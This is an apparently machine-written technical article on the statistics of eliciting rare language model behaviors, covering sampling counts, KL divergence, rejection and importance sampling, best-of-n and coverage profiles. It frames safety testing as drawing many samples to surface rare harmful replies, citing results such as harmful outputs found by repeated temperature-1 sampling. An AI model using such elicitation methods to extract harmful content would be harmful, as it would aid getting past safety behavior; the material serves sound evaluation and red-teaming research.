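# How many samples are needed to elicit behaviors a language model rarely produces

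## What is being counted when a behavior is rare?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. The software running the model draws one reply at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can get different replies. Most replies to a given prompt are similar, but occasionally the model gives out information it normally withholds, or solves a problem it fails on nearly every other attempt. Safety testers want to find the rare harmful replies before users do, and engineers want to find the rare correct ones, so both need to know how many replies to draw.

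The model builds a reply from tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the reply a "completion" and the distribution over completions a "policy". A plainer word for a completion is *output*. The *base model* is the model that supplies the outputs, before anyone trains, steers or filters it further. A finished chatbot can be a base model in this sense, although engineers often reserve the term for models without chat training.

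A *target behavior* is a set of outputs, and a *checker* is the person, program or second model that decides whether a given output belongs to the set. For example, in *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, for a 300-word review of *The Old Man and the Sea* and counted the replies that mentioned goblins. Their checker was one line of code that searched for the string "goblin". They drew 50 million replies, each cut off at 50 tokens, and about one in 9,000 contained the string. That fraction estimates the *per-sample probability*, p, which is the chance that one output to a fixed prompt shows the behavior.

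Researchers can compute the probability of any single output exactly, but they estimate p by sampling because it is a sum over every output in the set. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible outputs of 50 tokens, which is too many to find and add up all the ones that mention goblins. In most of their experiments on dangerous chemistry and biology questions in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead computed the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. As they acknowledge, a test for one sentence misses the same instructions in a different word order, which are just as harmful.

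### One hit, or none

Each draw misses the behavior with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a behavior has probability p on each draw, the number of draws n that gives a 95% chance of at least one hit satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p. A behavior with p = 1/10,000 takes about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of at least one hit, 46,000 for 99%, and 6,900 for an even chance.

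Drawing 1/p samples, here 10,000, gives one hit on average but only a 63% chance of at least one hit. These two quantities are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. A footnote equates the chance of at least one harmful output in a day with the expected number, which is one. But 37% of such days would have no harmful outputs, and others would have two or three.

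When the behavior is a correct answer to a mathematics or programming problem, the chance that at least one of k outputs is correct is called *pass@k*. For a single problem, the same formula gives pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one output is correct.

More often, testers have drawn n outputs without seeing the behavior and want to know how large p could still be. Solving the same equation, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, for p gives p ≈ 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, works well once n exceeds about 30. If 10,000 draws produce no hits, for example, p is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. This means that, whatever the true p, a tester who reports the 3/n bound after every empty run will report a false bound in at most about 5% of tests. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, which would require a prior view of how likely the behavior was.

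Even if a behavior's rate is at most 0.0003, a deployed model could produce it many times a day. Test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues point out, while deployed models answer billions a day. ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and OpenAI has since passed a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A behavior that appeared in 0.03% of 2.5 billion daily messages would occur 750,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one occurrence a day by counting alone, a tester would need 7.5 billion draws without a hit, equal to three days of ChatGPT's traffic.

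### What has to stay fixed

These formulas treat every draw as a toss of the same coin, so the model, prompt and sampling settings must stay fixed. *Temperature* controls how strongly the software favors likely tokens. At temperature 1, it samples from the model's own probabilities. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, so every draw gives the same output. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Greedy decoding produced a harmful reply to 1.6% of them, while 10,000 draws per request at temperature 1 produced at least one harmful reply to 74%. Many services also use a setting called top-p, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. If every output that shows the behavior contains a discarded token, p becomes exactly zero, and no number of draws will show what the model would do under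 looser settings. Xun and colleagues left both temperature and top-p at 1, so no tokens were discarded.

The prompt has to stay fixed because even a minor rewording can change p by orders of magnitude. Samples aren't independent when a service returns a stored reply instead of generating a new one, or when they are successive turns of one conversation, since each turn depends on those before it. If the provider updates the model during the test, the count mixes two values of p. The formulas also assume that the checker is reliable, which is harder to ensure when the behavior is rarer than the checker's mistakes.

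### Seeing, estimating and imitating

The number of samples needed depends a good deal on whether the goal is to see the behavior once, estimate its probability p, or produce outputs that follow some target distribution.

If a behavior has probability p per draw, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/p draws. Estimating p precisely takes many more, because the precision depends on the number of hits. In n draws, the expected number of hits is np and the standard deviation is close to √(np), so the relative error is roughly 1/√(np). Xun and colleagues required at least 500 hits to keep this error below 5%. With p = 1/10,000, collecting 500 hits takes about five million draws, roughly 170 times as many as a 95% chance of seeing the behavior once.

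Small counts leave wide margins. A single hit in 10,000 draws is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any p from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, a range of more than two hundredfold. Ten hits in 10,000 draws narrow this to between 0.00048 and 0.0018. (Angell and colleagues use the second case to show how noisy their own reference estimates are, though a slip in the exponent makes their upper limit ten times too small.)

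We can also know p without being able to produce a single example. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* illustrates this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a 256-bit number that behaves as if it were random. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but we can easily estimate the probability that a random input has it, which is about 1 in 2^256. In the paper, the inputs are random and the model runs at temperature 0, but the distinction between finding an example and estimating its probability also applies when the randomness comes from sampling the model's outputs.

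Imitating, by contrast, requires hits in their natural proportions. Suppose a researcher wants to know what the goblin reviews look like, such as whether the goblins appear as a metaphor or because the model has confused the book with another. A review written by hand, or by a model told to mention goblins, would satisfy the checker but wouldn't show what the model does unprompted. The simplest way to get hits in the right proportions is *rejection sampling*, which means drawing from the base model and keeping only the hits. Each hit takes 1/p draws on average. The hits follow the base model's distribution *conditioned* on the behavior, in which misses have probability zero and hits keep their relative frequencies.

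### From probabilities to KL divergence

The target distribution often comes from a source other than the base model's own hits, such as a second model fine-tuned to show the behavior. An output's *density ratio* is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the base model. A ratio of 50 means that the target distribution produces the output fifty times as often as the base model does.

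*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes how rejection sampling extends to such targets. The method draws outputs from the base model and keeps each one with probability equal to its density ratio divided by M, where M is a number at least as large as the biggest density ratio. The kept outputs follow the target distribution exactly, and on average one draw in M is kept. For the base model's own hits, M is 1/p.

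The biggest density ratio can be enormous, or infinite, on account of a handful of odd outputs. Researchers therefore tend to summarize the gap between two distributions by an average, the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*. Writing T(y) for the probability of output y under the target distribution and B(y) for its probability under the base model,

KL(T ‖ B) = Σ T(y) ln [T(y) / B(y)],

where the sum runs over all outputs. In words, it is the average logarithm of the density ratio over outputs of the target distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and one nat stands for a factor of e, about 2.72. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the *bit*, a factor of two. One nat equals 1.44 bits.

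KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Swapping T and B can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. To judge how hard it is to reach T by sampling from B, we put T first, so that the average is over the outputs we hope to find.

What does this have to do with p? Let T be the base model conditioned on a behavior of probability p. Conditioning removes the misses and scales up every hit by the same factor, 1/p, so that the probabilities again add up to one. The density ratio is therefore 1/p for every output that T can produce. The average of a constant is the constant, and so

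KL(T ‖ B) = ln(1/p).

*Lower tails via relative entropy* (Kozma and Samotij, 2021), a paper about random graphs, proves this identity, which is not specific to language models. For p = 1/10,000, it gives ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats, or 13.3 bits. The goblin reviews are at 9.11 nats. So "one in ten thousand", "9.21 nats away" and "about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance" all describe the same rarity, and each further nat multiplies the number of draws by e. Theorems on sample size address how far this exponential rule holds for other targets. In the opposite direction, KL(B ‖ T) is infinite because the base model produces misses and T never does.

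The identity holds for the conditioned base model and for no other distribution that always shows the behavior. Take any such distribution Q. On every hit, its density ratio against the base model equals its density ratio against T multiplied by 1/p. Averaging the logarithms gives

KL(Q ‖ B) = ln(1/p) + KL(Q ‖ T).

The last term is never negative, so T is the closest distribution to the base model that shows the behavior every time. Other distributions that always show it can be much further away. For example, a model could be trained to answer every request for a review with one fixed sentence about goblins. If the base model gives that sentence a probability of 10^−30, the trained model is 69 nats away, even though the base model mentions goblins at all once in 9,000 draws. Treating those 69 nats as the rarity of goblins would underestimate their probability by 26 orders of magnitude.

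Selection also shifts a distribution. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n outputs, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. An output y can win only if it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − B(y))^n, where B(y) is its probability under the base model. This is at most n × B(y), so best-of-n cannot multiply any output's probability by more than n, and its KL divergence from the base model cannot exceed ln n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) starts from this expression and looks for tighter estimates. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the bound ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 8.21 nats for n = 10,000. For the KL divergence in the other direction, its bound is n − 1 − ln n, or nearly 10,000 nats. The actual divergence depends on the score. If the score only separates hits from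 misses and the base model's hit probability p is 1/10,000, best-of-10,000 returns a hit 63% of the time and its divergence from the base model is only 5.2 nats.

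## Why does the number of samples grow exponentially with KL divergence?

When the target is the base model's own outputs that show the behavior, the exponential rule mostly restates a probability in nats. If the behavior has probability p, the KL divergence is ln(1/p) and finding an example takes about 1/p draws. For other targets, such as a fine-tuned model, the ratio of the target's probability to the base model's differs from output to output, and the number of draws depends on how closely one wants to imitate the target. Reproducing the target exactly takes about as many draws as the largest ratio, while estimating the target's averages takes a number near the typical ratio, which is exp(KL).

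### Exact copies

Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann published in 1951, copies the target distribution exactly. It keeps a draw y with probability r(y)/M, where r(y) = T(y)/B(y) is the density ratio. The chance of drawing y and then keeping it is therefore B(y) × r(y)/M = T(y)/M, which is proportional to the target probability T(y). Summed over all outputs, the chance of keeping a draw is 1/M.

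Suppose there are three possible replies. The base model gives them with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the target gives each a third of the time. The density ratios are 0.37, 3.7 and 33, so M is 33. The sampler keeps the rarest reply every time it comes up, the middle one a ninth of the time and the most common one 1/90 of the time. Each reply therefore accounts for a kept output on 1% of draws. In total, the sampler keeps 3% of draws, so it needs about 33 draws per kept output.

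The chance that n draws all fail is (1 − 1/M)^n, which is at most e^(−n/M). *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) shows in its review of the method that n = M ln(1/δ) draws are enough to reduce this chance to at most δ. With M = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, that is about 30,000 draws. This matches the 3/p rule for seeing a behavior once, because M = 1/p when the target distribution is the base model's own outputs that show the behavior.

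M can be extremely large for long outputs. For example, suppose a reply consists of 1,000 choices between two words. The base model picks either word with even odds, and a fine-tuned model picks the first word 60% of the time. Each first word multiplies the density ratio by 1.2, and each second word multiplies it by 0.8. The ratio is largest when the reply contains only first words, where it reaches 1.2^1000, or about 10^79. The fine-tuned model produces that reply with a probability of about 10^−222, so it will practically never appear, but exact sampling still requires an M of at least 10^79 to allow for it.

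### Typical outputs

The replies that the fine-tuned model typically produces have much smaller ratios. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum of 1,000 terms, each either ln 1.2 = 0.182 or ln 0.8 = −0.223. A typical reply from the fine-tuned model has about 600 first words, give or take 15. Across the fine-tuned model's replies, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 6.3 nats and a mean of 20.1 nats, which is by definition the KL divergence.

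Suppose every output of the target had a log ratio of exactly KL. The base model would then give each one e^(−KL) times the probability that the target gives it. Since the target probabilities add up to one, the base probabilities of these outputs add up to e^(−KL), so about one base draw in e^KL would be an output that the target produces. In the example, that is one draw in 560 million. The number of draws grows exponentially because each independent choice adds to the KL divergence and multiplies the number of draws needed. Doubling the reply to 2,000 choices doubles the KL divergence to 40 nats and squares the number of draws.

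Real log ratios vary around their average, so this argument is only approximate. Two sets of theorems account for the variation, one for picking a single draw that passes for an output of the target and the other for estimating an average from all the draws.

### Picking one draw out of n

Block and Polyanskiy ask how many base draws are needed to pick one whose distribution is close to the target. They measure closeness by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. If the total variation is ε = 0.1, the frequency of any behavior among the picked outputs is within ten percentage points of its frequency under the target.

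Their method is von Neumann's with the extreme outputs left out. One chooses a cutoff M, ignores every output whose density ratio exceeds it, and runs the ordinary sampler on the rest. The total error is at most the target's share of ignored outputs plus the chance that the sampler keeps nothing. KL divergence limits the first part. Log ratios average KL over the target's outputs, so only a share of about ε can have log ratios above KL/ε, much as at most a tenth of households can earn over ten times the average income. (Log ratios can be negative, unlike incomes, but allowing for this adds at most 0.37 nats to the KL in the numerator.) A cutoff of exp(KL/ε) therefore leaves out a share of about ε, and the number of draws is of the same order. The theorem itself has looser constants,

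n ≥ (2/(1 − ε)) ln(2/ε) exp(4 KL/ε),

and the 4 matters a great deal inside an exponent.

This guarantee is useless for the 1,000 choices because, with ε = 0.1, even the tighter exp(KL/ε) is e^201, or about 10^87, which is more samples than exact sampling needs. The method needs far fewer samples than the guarantee suggests if one knows the actual distribution of ratios. Leaving out replies with more than 620 first words discards about 9% of the target and lowers M to 2 × 10^12, so roughly 10^13 draws keep the total error below 0.1.

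Other ways of choosing among n draws could not do much better than this because, like best-of-n, they can raise an output's probability at most n-fold. If output y has a density ratio above n, the sampler's probability for y falls short of the target's by at least T(y) − nB(y). The sum of these shortfalls is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the sampler and the target. For the 1,000 choices, this bound is still above 0.1 at 5 × 10^11 draws.

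Block and Polyanskiy prove that the exp(KL/ε) bound is tight for some pairs of distributions, up to the constant in the exponent. Their hard cases have only two outcomes. For example, suppose that a fine-tuned model gives one particular reply 20% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model, which gives that reply once in ten billion draws. The KL divergence is only 4.1 nats, because it is an average over the fine-tuned model's outputs and the other 80% add nothing to it. exp(4.1) is about 60, but 60 draws from the base model would almost never include that reply. Getting within 0.1 of the fine-tuned model's distribution means producing the reply at least 10% of the time, which takes about a billion draws.

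*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses the same analysis as the basis for a method of selecting language model outputs, but with an imperfect scoring model instead of known density ratios.

### Using all the draws

Often nobody needs an output that passes for the target's, only an average, such as the share of a fine-tuned model's replies that contain an insult. *Importance sampling* estimates this from the base model's replies. Let f(y) be 1 if reply y contains an insult and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

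(1/n) × [f(y₁) r(y₁) + … + f(yₙ) r(yₙ)],

so a reply that the fine-tuned model gives fifty times as often as the base model counts fifty times. The estimate is right on average for any n. In a single run it can be badly off, because most of the total may rest on replies that are too rare to have come up.

Chatterjee and Diaconis worked out when this happens in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (2018). Their main theorem has two halves, and the proofs of both split the outputs into those with small density ratios and those with large ones.

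The first half shows that fewer than exp(KL) draws are too few. Let n = exp(KL − t) for some positive t, and set a cutoff a = exp(KL − t/2). The density ratio averages 1 over base draws, so it exceeds a on any one draw with probability at most 1/a, and on at least one of the n draws with probability at most n/a = e^(−t/2). When no draw exceeds the cutoff, the estimate includes only outputs below it. If the target's log ratios are mostly near KL, those outputs are a small part of the target, so the estimate is too low even in the simplest case, where f(y) = 1 for every reply and the true answer is 1.

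For the second half, take n = exp(KL + t) and cut at a = exp(KL + t/2). Outputs above the cut are now a small part of the target, so leaving them out does little harm. Below the cut no reply counts more than a times, which limits the random error to √(a/n) = e^(−t/4). For a yes-or-no property, the average error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(ln r > KL + t/2),

where P is the probability under the target. The square root becomes small once t/2 is well beyond the usual spread of the log ratio.

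So exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient, up to a factor that depends on the spread. For long outputs made of many independent choices, the KL divergence grows with the length and the spread grows only with the square root of the length, so the threshold becomes sharp on a logarithmic scale. The transition can still cover a very wide range in the number of draws. For the 1,000 choices, the spread of 6.3 nats is a factor of about 500 in either direction. When we estimate the quantity whose true value is 1, a typical run gives about 0.06 with a million draws (one standard deviation below the threshold), about a third with 560 million (at the threshold), and still only about three quarters with 3 × 10^11 (one standard deviation above).

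The guarantee is also loose. Reducing the first error term alone to 0.1 takes 10,000 × exp(KL) samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best possible error bounds, and exp(KL) is better treated as an order of magnitude than as a sample size for a planned test.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives a shorter argument for why fewer draws aren't enough. Importance sampling takes n equally weighted draws, which represent the base model, and reweights them to represent the target. The KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights is at most ln n, which it reaches when a single draw carries all the weight. If the two sets of weights are to represent the two distributions, the KL divergence between the distributions can't be much more than ln n either.

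People often divide the weights by their sum, for instance when they know the density ratios only up to a constant factor. The estimate of the constant function 1 is then always exactly 1, so it can no longer show that there are too few samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the sample-size threshold is the same with normalized weights. Below it, the estimated share of low-ratio outputs in the target will nearly always be 100%, even when the true share is close to zero.

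### Rare behaviors

An average error of 0.01 is fine for a behavior with a rate of 0.3, but too large if the rate is one in 10,000. For rare behaviors, Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate theorem about the relative error. The threshold is again the exponential of a KL divergence, but now it is the divergence of the target conditioned on the behavior from the distribution that supplies the draws.

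Plain sampling is the special case of importance sampling in which the base model is both the target and the source of the draws. Every density ratio is then 1, and the estimate is the number of hits divided by n. The base model conditioned on a behavior of probability p has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the base model, so the threshold is exp(ln(1/p)) = 1/p samples. The threshold is sharp because the log ratio between these two distributions is the same for every hit. The theorem's error bound is (np)^(−1/4), while the actual relative error is about (np)^(−1/2). With 500 expected hits, the bound is 21% and the actual error is about 4.5%.

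The theorem becomes more useful when the draws come from somewhere else. Chatterjee and Diaconis take the example of getting at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. Its probability is 1.5 × 10^−17, so plain sampling takes more than 10^16 draws. Suppose we instead toss a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and correct for the bias with weights. The fair coin's 90-head sequences are only 1.6 nats from what the biased coin produces, and the threshold falls to about five draws. (The paper prints 10^45 and 10^28 for the two sample sizes, but neither figure agrees with a direct calculation from the binomial distribution.)

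For language models, the biased coin would be a steered, prompted or fine-tuned version of the model, and a good one is hard to build. Xun and colleagues compared the hits from several such versions with the base model's. In one comparison, hits from a version fine-tuned on the hits from millions of draws were 3.1 nats away from the base model's, while hits from a version with a carefully selected system prompt were 25.1 nats away. By the exp(KL) rule, importance sampling would need a few dozen hits from the first version and around 80 billion from the second.

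### Why the variance gives a larger number

The traditional way to plan importance sampling is to calculate the variance of the estimate. This depends on the average density ratio over the target's outputs, which equals the *chi-squared divergence* plus one. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio instead, so its exponential is never larger than the average ratio.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, review a bound based on the variance. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the normalized estimate from n draws is at most 4/n times the average ratio. So a number of draws well above the average ratio is always enough to keep this error small, whatever the spread.

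For the 1,000 choices, the average ratio is 1.04^1000, or about 10^17, compared with the KL threshold of 6 × 10^8. Most of that average comes from replies with around 690 first words. Their ratios are enormous, but the fine-tuned model produces a reply with that many only about once in a billion times. If someone used 10^17 draws from the base model to estimate the quantity whose true value is 1, nearly every run would land within a few percent of the truth, even though the standard deviation would be about 1. The standard deviation is that large because of a minute chance of drawing one of the extreme replies, which would send the estimate into the tens of millions.

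Sanz-Alonso and Wang also prove that the variance count can be necessary, provided the density ratios of the target's outputs cluster around their average. This condition holds when the target is the base model's own hits, because all the ratios are equal, and both rules then give 1/p. It fails in the 1,000-choice example, where a typical ratio is more than a hundred million times smaller than the average. Sanz-Alonso and Wang acknowledge that the condition may fail in problems with many dimensions, and sampling a long reply is such a problem.

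The number of samples needed also depends on what is being estimated. Sanz-Alonso's earlier argument, applied to chi-squared divergence, shows that estimating the average density ratio itself takes the larger number of samples. That average depends on outputs that are rare even for the target, but the rate of a behavior usually doesn't. The KL count is therefore normally the better guide for measuring behaviors, with a generous allowance for the spread.

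Many people estimate the variance from the sample and stop drawing when it is small, but Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this can fail badly. Before any high-ratio output has appeared, all the weights are small, and so is the estimated variance. They prove that for any tolerance there is a fixed number of draws by which the check will probably have been passed, however far apart the two distributions are. They suggest looking instead at the share of the total weight that falls on the heaviest draw. A large share shows that there are too few draws, but a small share is only reassuring, not conclusive. In their counterexample, half of the target's probability is on one output that the base model almost never produces, and the weights look perfectly even until that output is drawn.

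Chatterjee and Diaconis doubt that practitioners can compute the KL divergence in advance, since people use importance sampling precisely when they don't understand the target well. This is easier for a fine-tuned language model, because one can draw replies from it, compute each reply's probability under both models, and average the log ratios. This gives the KL divergence and the spread of the log ratios, although a few hundred replies could still miss a rare group with very large ratios.

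### How far best-of-n can move a model

Best-of-n sampling shows the same exponential relationship from the other side, since here one fixes the number of draws and asks how many nats they buy. Suppose that scores never tie and that no single output has more than a tiny probability. Let u be the share of base outputs that score lower than y. For y to win, one of the n draws has to be y and the other n − 1 have to score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by

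n × u^(n−1).

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves this formula for continuous scores. With n = 10, the best outputs become ten times as likely, and an output of median quality becomes about one-fiftieth as likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winners, ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The winner's u is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of its logarithm is −1/n. The result is the earlier bound, here as an equality:

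KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or about ln n − 1 for large n. Moving the model by k nats in this way therefore takes about e^(k+1) draws.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that this formula is an upper bound, although papers on language models had used it as if it were exact for years. A language model's outputs are discrete, so each covers a range of values of u, and best-of-n can't favor the top of that range over the bottom. The varying ratios within each range are therefore replaced by their average, which can only lower the KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* gives a different proof of the same bound that also allows tied scores, and finds that the formula is exact when scores are continuous and never tie.

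The gap between the formula and the true KL divergence generally becomes large when n is well above one divided by the best reply's probability, because further draws change nothing once the best reply has appeared. For example, if a model has two equally likely replies and one scores higher, best-of-n returns the better reply with probability 1 − 2^(−n). Its KL divergence from the base model can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* includes tests on Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, with prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" The model has few likely answers to such a question, and the formula was already loose at around 20 draws.

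The gap is negligible when scores are distinct and the draws are unlikely to include the same reply twice. For example, if no reply has a probability above one in a billion, the gap is at most 0.002 nats for n = 1,000. Long replies usually meet this condition, which may be why the formula went unchallenged.

A pass-or-fail checker violates the other condition because nearly all its scores are ties. Suppose the base model passes with probability 1/10,000. With n = 1,000, best-of-n usually finds no passing reply and returns an ordinary failing one. Even if no two replies are identical, its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.56 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. With n = 1,000,000, it almost always returns a passing reply but cannot rank the passing replies, so its KL divergence levels off at ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats, while the formula gives 12.8. Published curves that plot a model's score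 against KL divergence computed from the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-n moves the model.

With a pass-or-fail checker, there is little reason to fix n in advance. One can instead draw until the first pass, as in rejection sampling, and the resulting distribution is exactly ln(1/p) nats from the model's original one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* also shows how to estimate this divergence from the number of draws alone. If the first pass comes on draw m, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(m − 1), which is correct on average. For example, a first pass on draw 10,000 gives an estimate of 9.8 nats. When passes are rare, an estimate from a single run has a standard deviation of about 1.3 nats, which is a factor of nearly four in the implied number of draws.

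## When does KL divergence give the wrong number of samples?

KL divergence averages the log density ratio over all of a target's outputs, but a tester usually cares about only a few of them. The divergence between two models can therefore be large because of wording unrelated to the behavior, or small even when one model shows the behavior ten billion times as often as the other.

Suppose a trained model is at KL divergence D from the base model, and a checker sorts every output into hits and misses. The trained model produces a hit with probability q and the base model with probability p. The total divergence then splits into three parts:

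D = [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] + q × KL(hits) + (1 − q) × KL(misses).

The part in brackets is the divergence between the two models' hit rates. KL(hits) measures how differently the models distribute probability among the hits, and KL(misses) does the same for the misses. Neither can be negative, so the part in brackets is at most D. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, by which replacing each output with something computed from it, here the checker's verdict, never increases KL divergence.

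Write h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) for the binary entropy of q in nats, which is at most 0.69. The part in brackets is at least q ln(1/p) − h(q), and solving for p gives

p ≥ exp(−(D + h(q))/q).

So if a trained model shows a behavior often, its KL divergence D from the base model gives a useful lower bound on the base model's rate. Suppose D = 10. If the trained model always shows the behavior, the base model needs at most e^10, or about 22,000, draws per hit on average. The limit rises to about 96,000 draws if the trained model shows the behavior 90% of the time, and to about 2 × 10^9 at 50%. At 10% it is 7 × 10^44, which is too large to be useful. The limit grows this quickly because its exponent is divided by q, the trained model's rate. A model that rarely shows the behavior can have an enormous density ratio on the hits without raising D much, because D averages the log ratio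 over all of the model's samples.

These limits are attainable if training changes only how often hits occur, and not the relative frequencies among hits or among misses. The last two terms are then zero, and the bound is exact to within a negligible amount. The same calculation in reverse shows that a KL limit rules out little. For example, a model 10 nats from its base can show a behavior 39% of the time even if the base shows it only once in a trillion samples.

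The KL divergence gives a lower bound on p but no upper bound. All 10 nats may come from the last two terms, in which case the base model shows the behavior exactly as often as the trained model does.

### A small divergence and a trillion draws

Suppose the base model shows a behavior once in 10^12 draws and a fine-tuned version shows it 1% of the time, with no other change. The base model takes 10^12 draws on average to produce the behavior, but exp(KL) gives an estimate of only 1.25. Outputs that show the behavior have a density ratio of 10^10, or a log ratio of 23 nats, but they make up only 1% of the fine-tuned model's outputs. The other 99% have a log ratio of −0.01, so the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, is 0.22 nats.

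The exp(KL) theorems still hold here because they allow a small error in imitating the fine-tuned model. A single draw from the base model imitates an output of the fine-tuned model to within a total variation distance of 0.01, and the behavior lies entirely within that error.

This matters when a developer tests one version of a model and releases a slightly different one. A million draws from the old version would almost certainly contain no hits, while 300 draws from the new version would have a 95% chance of showing the behavior. Because the divergence is only 0.22 nats, the developer might wrongly conclude that the old test still applies. The developer could also underestimate the divergence. If they estimate it from 50 replies of the new model, there is a 60% chance that none is a hit, which would give an estimate of −0.01 nats.

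### Changes of style

KL divergence can also overestimate the number of samples needed, because it counts differences that the checker ignores. Suppose each reply has 30 places where the base model picks one of two synonyms with even odds, and the fine-tuned model always picks the first. Each place adds ln 2 to the divergence, for a total of 20.8 nats, and it takes 2^30 draws on average, or about a billion, to get a reply from the base model that matches all 30 choices. But suppose the checker looks only for insults, which appear in one reply in a hundred from both models because the choice of synonyms has no bearing on them. About 300 draws from either model then give a 95% chance of seeing one.

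*SemanticFold* (2026) tests something similar on a small scale, with a method that compresses the text a language model processes. It compares versions of Qwen3-1.7B that use this compression with the original on 450 prompts, at the point where the model gives its answer. One modification reduced the average divergence from 1.40 to 0.53 nats. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.1 to +6.2, so there may have been no real change.

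### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, keep the whole distribution of density ratios instead of its average. Their *coverage profile* gives, for each number N, the share of the target's outputs whose density ratio is at least N:

Cov_N = P(T(y)/B(y) ≥ N), for outputs y drawn from the target T.

With several prompts, the share is taken over all of them. Low values are good because they mean few of the target's outputs are much rarer under the base model. For the fine-tuned model with the trillion-draw behavior, Cov_N is 1% for every N from 2 to 10^10 and zero after that. The profile therefore shows both how many outputs are hard to reach and how hard they are, whereas KL divergence combines the two into a single number, 0.22 nats.

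KL divergence does limit the coverage profile. For N above e,

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e).

This is a sharper form of the argument used earlier to bound the share of outputs above the rejection sampler's cutoff. Adding 1/r − 1 to each log ratio ln r, where r is the density ratio, makes every term nonnegative without raising the average. An output with a ratio of at least N still contributes at least ln N − 1 = ln(N/e).

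The bound can be exact or very loose. For the trillion-draw behavior at N = 10^10, it gives 1.0%, which is the true value. The reply made of 1,000 two-way choices has a KL divergence of 20.1 nats from its base. For that reply, the bound allows up to 74% of outputs to have ratios above 2 × 10^12, but the true share is about 9%. Chen and colleagues prove that no bound based on KL alone can be much tighter, because some pairs of models nearly reach this bound.

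Suppose that a share Cov_M of the target's outputs, at most half, has a density ratio of M or more. Chen and colleagues show that best-of-n with n ≥ 2M ln(1/ε) then earns an average reward within Cov_M + ε of the target's, on a scale from 0 to 1. This holds because rejection sampling could imitate the rest of the target with that many draws, and best-of-n scores at least as well on the same draws because it keeps the highest-scoring one. For example, if 5% of the target's outputs have ratios of 1,000 or more and ε is 0.01, about 9,210 draws bring best-of-n within six percentage points of the target's success rate.

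Coverage is also necessary, in a weaker sense. Chen and colleagues construct a checker that accepts exactly those outputs whose density ratio is at least 2n. A sample from the target passes with probability Cov_2n. A sample from the base model passes with probability at most Cov_2n/(2n), so the probability that at least one of n samples passes is at most Cov_2n/2. Best-of-n's success probability is therefore at least Cov_2n/2 below the target's.

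That checker is the worst possible one, and real checkers often accept outputs that the target would never produce. In the example of the 30 synonyms, every output of the fine-tuned model has a density ratio of 2^30, so the coverage profile stays at 100% up to about a billion. This is as misleading about insults as the 20.8 nats were. The coverage profile shows the tail that an average hides, but it still counts differences that are irrelevant to the behavior.

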